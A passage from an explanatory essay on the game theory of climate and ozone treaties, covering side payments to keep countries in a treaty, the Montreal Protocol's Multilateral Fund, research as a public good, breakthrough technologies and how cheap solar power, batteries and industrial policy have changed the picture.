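| 10 | 6 | 104 | 580 |
| 20 | 10 | 300 | 780 |
| 44 | 20 | 1,260 | 1,260 |

When the large country's benefit is 10, the treaty has six members, who abate 15 each. The five ordinary members would each gain 93 by leaving, so they need 465 in total to stay. The large country would lose 487.5 by leaving, so it can pay them that amount and still be better off than if it left.

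Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge find the same pattern, although their published figures for a single payer are somewhat too low. They report that a treaty of ten needs a benefit of 15.9, but their own stability condition gives 18.9. With two payers, the benefit needed rises to about 129, because each would like to leave and let the other pay. With three or more large countries in the treaty, payments cannot make it stable. Differences in abatement costs alone don't help either.

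A large, rich country may well gain twenty times as much from abatement as a small, poor one. The condition that there be only one or two payers is harder to meet for climate change, because several large economies could each wait for the others to pay.

In *International Cooperation for Sale* (2001), Barrett found that payments can greatly increase cooperation if countries differ enough. In his model, countries either abate or pollute. Some gain so little from abatement that they would never join a treaty without payments, so paying them does not give them a reason to stay out of a treaty they would otherwise have joined.

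Suppose it costs a country 8.5 to cut its pollution. Ten rich countries each gain 1 from every country's cut, and ten poor countries gain nothing. Nine rich countries can form a treaty in which each gets 9 − 8.5 = 0.5. None of them leaves, because the other eight would then stop cutting. Each further cut is worth 9 to the nine members together, so they can afford to pay each of the ten poor countries 8.5 to cut. The number of cuts rises from nine to 19. Each member's payoff rises from 0.5 to about 1.1, and the tenth rich country still benefits without cutting or paying.

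### When the prospect of money keeps countries out

Payments can also reduce cooperation if a country has to stay out of the treaty to receive them. *Incentives to Participate in an International Environmental Agreement* (Hoel and Schneider, 1997) models a treaty whose members pay outsiders just enough to cover the cost of cutting emissions further. The model also assumes that outsiders suffer a loss for not joining, such as disapproval or exclusion from trade agreements, which grows with the number of members.

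In the units of the running example, their case of 20 countries corresponds to a loss of about 5.6 for each country in the treaty:

| | Without payments | With payments |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 14 | 3 |
| Each member abates | 14 | 3 |
| Each outsider abates | 1 | 4 |
| Total abatement | 202 | 77 |

Without payments, a member of the 14-country treaty would gain 71.5 by leaving, slightly less than the 72 it would lose through disapproval. With payments, a member that left would also avoid paying its share to the outsiders. This would raise its gain from leaving to 107.5, so the treaty would shrink. Hoel and Schneider add that payments might make staying out more respectable, which would weaken the treaty further.

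Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge argue that this result depends heavily on how the model treats disapproval. Without disapproval, payments help in the running example. Two countries would pay the other 18 to abate 3 each, and total abatement would be 58, compared with 26 under the usual treaty of three. Expected payments therefore do the most harm where disapproval would otherwise have kept many countries in the treaty. Negotiators can avoid much of the problem by paying only members and deciding in advance which countries qualify.

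### The Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which began work in 1991, follows both rules. It pays only developing countries that have joined the protocol, so a developing country gets nothing by staying out, and a rich country cannot qualify by refusing to contribute.

The fund covers the "incremental cost" of giving up the chemicals the treaty controls, meaning the extra cost of the cleaner method. It has paid to re-equip refrigerator factories, close chemical plants, train repair technicians and staff government ozone offices. Rich countries contribute roughly in proportion to their shares of the UN budget. A committee of seven rich and seven developing countries approves the spending. Contributions since 1991 exceed $4 billion, and the parties agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

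Under its longer agreements, the fund pays in instalments and checks that a country has met its targets before releasing the next instalment. This gives governments a continuing reason to comply, although it cannot stop private firms from breaking the law. In 1999, for example, the fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories, but some firms there later produced CFCs illegally.

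Replacing CFCs cost so little compared with the benefits that rich countries could easily afford these payments. *Who will win the ozone game?* argues that developing countries did not exploit their strong bargaining position. If the fund covers only a country's extra costs, most of the gain from its participation goes to other countries. But demanding much more could have led rich countries to pay late or not at all. Finus notes that other environmental protocols also provide for transfers but have large payment backlogs.

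Kyoto's negotiators paid for participation in another way, with surplus emission permits. According to Barrett, Russia and other former communist economies took part because of these permits. In 2005, Russia's emissions were almost 29 per cent below its limit, so it had valuable permits without having to cut emissions in return.

Climate policy also involves far larger sums. In 2024 rich countries agreed to lead in raising $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035, more than 900 times the Multilateral Fund's recent annual budget. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the climate money includes loans and help with adapting to a warmer climate. Still, parliaments will find it much harder to keep approving such large payments, especially if they doubt that other rich countries will pay their share.

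### Why countries spend too little on research

Cheaper clean technology reduces the need for payments. Barrett argues that stabilising the amount of carbon dioxide in the air at any level will eventually require a "technological revolution", because net emissions have to fall to zero.

But research is itself a public good if every country can use the results. Suppose an invention halves the cost of abatement in the running example. Even without a treaty, each country would then abate 2 instead of 1, and its payoff would rise from 19.5 to 39. That is a gain of 19.5 for each country and 390 for all 20 together. If the research cost 100, it would be well worth funding for the countries as a group, but no country would pay for it alone.

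Harstad identifies another strategic reason for each country to underinvest in green technology and let others build it. A country with little of this technology will probably emit more, and the others may respond by emitting less and investing more.

### Breakthrough technologies

In *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (2006), Barrett considers treaties that fund research and then require countries to adopt the resulting technology. In his model, as described by Hoel and de Zeeuw in *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental* (2009), the technology needs a fixed amount of research, and each country that adopts it gives every country the same benefit, set here at 1.

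Countries may fund the research voluntarily. If everyone's contribution is essential, a country that pays less loses the technology, and paying more brings no extra benefit. Getting countries to adopt the technology is harder. If adopting it costs 0.9, every country does so without a treaty. If it costs 4.5, five countries can form a treaty in which each gains 0.5 before research costs, but a sixth would rather stay out and benefit for free. Barrett therefore concludes that treaties focused on breakthrough technologies generally do no better than other treaties.

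His exception is a technology with increasing returns, which becomes more attractive as more countries use it. Suppose adoption costs 6 at first and falls by 0.3 for each other country that adopts. The cost is 0.9 once 17 others have adopted, so the remaining countries want to adopt too. Such a technology has a tipping point, as a standard with network effects does.

Hoel and de Zeeuw reach a more hopeful conclusion because they assume that further research makes adoption cheaper. Countries can then fund enough research to lower each country's adoption cost to 1 or less, and all of them adopt voluntarily. They can do even better with a treaty that sets research at the level that minimises the combined cost of research and adoption.

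Take 20 countries and suppose that adoption costs 100/(10 + M) if they spend M on research in total:

| Outcome | Research | Adoption cost | Countries adopting | Payoff of each adopter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fund research voluntarily | 90 | 1 | 20 | 14.5 |
| Treaty of 19 | 33.6 | 2.3 | 19 | 14.9 |
| Joint optimum | 34.7 | 2.2 | 20 | 16.0 |

The treaty of 19 is stable because no country gains by leaving. If one left, the other 18 would do better by dissolving the treaty and returning to the first outcome, and the leaver would then get 14.5 instead of 14.9.

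This depends on countries expecting voluntary research to succeed, but there is another equilibrium with no research at all. If countries expected that instead, a treaty would need only seven members to be worthwhile, and the other 13 would free ride. The large treaty also requires each member to adopt a technology that costs it 2.3 and brings it a benefit of only 1, so members would have to trust one another to comply. Voluntary research costs almost three times as much, but it makes adoption worthwhile for each country acting alone. If compliance is doubtful, that security seems worth giving up 0.4.

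### What cheap solar power and batteries have changed

For some technologies, including most new renewable power, costs have already fallen far enough for this to happen. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, put the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack at $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, down from more than $1,000 in 2010. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence, another research firm, counted more than 20 million electric cars and plug-in hybrids sold in 2025, about a fifth more than in 2024.

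Countries with modest climate commitments are adopting these technologies too. Pakistan made most of its 2030 emissions target conditional on foreign support, yet it imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, according to the energy think tank Ember. Households and factories bought them largely to escape expensive, unreliable grid power. Ethiopia banned imports of petrol and diesel cars in 2024 because it wanted to spend less on foreign fuel and had its own hydropower. Even in the United States, solar panels and batteries made up about four-fifths of the generating capacity that developers planned to add in 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration.

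These purchases are strong evidence that countries will adopt clean technology without being paid or threatened when it saves them money. They are weaker evidence that emissions are falling, because a country with growing electricity demand can add solar panels and keep its coal plants running. Closing a working coal plant may be costly even when a new solar farm is cheaper than a new coal plant.

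Some emissions also remain expensive to cut. Around 60 per cent of the carbon dioxide from making cement comes from heating limestone, which releases the gas whatever fuel the kiln burns. Clean steel usually costs more than ordinary steel. Low-carbon jet fuel costs at least twice as much as fossil jet fuel and made up less than 1 per cent of airlines' fuel in 2025. An airline or cement maker that switches alone bears the extra cost, so the original dilemma remains in these industries.

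### Treaties or industrial policy?

National policies explain much of the fall in costs. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar power from 2000, which created a market that Chinese manufacturers later supplied. China began subsidising electric cars in 2009, six years before the Paris Agreement. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, estimates that Chinese support for the industry totalled at least $230 billion by the end of 2023. The Chinese government wanted cleaner cities, less imported oil and a leading position in a new export industry.

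This support made abatement cheaper for other countries, but the policy was worthwhile for China even without counting that benefit. Industrial policy can therefore produce some of the research and manufacturing experience that the public-good model predicts countries will leave to others. It can also slow the spread of the resulting technology, as when the United States imposed a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese electric cars in 2024 to protect its own manufacturers.

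American sales of electric cars show the effect of national policy more directly. Congress ended the tax credit for these cars on 30 September 2025. Buyers rushed to beat the deadline, and sales then fell sharply in the last quarter of the year. The United States was a party to the Paris Agreement throughout, so its later withdrawal cannot explain the fall.

Treaties may still have contributed indirectly to the fall in costs. Kyoto and Paris gave governments a reason to set renewable energy targets, and investors may have expected those targets to last. But because governments had domestic reasons to act too, nobody can say how much of the fall would have happened without the treaties.

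International pledges to fund research have a discouraging record. At the 2015 Paris climate conference, 20 governments launched Mission Innovation and pledged to double their spending on clean energy research within five years, but as a group they missed the target. Governments faced no penalty for falling short and could still use what the others discovered.
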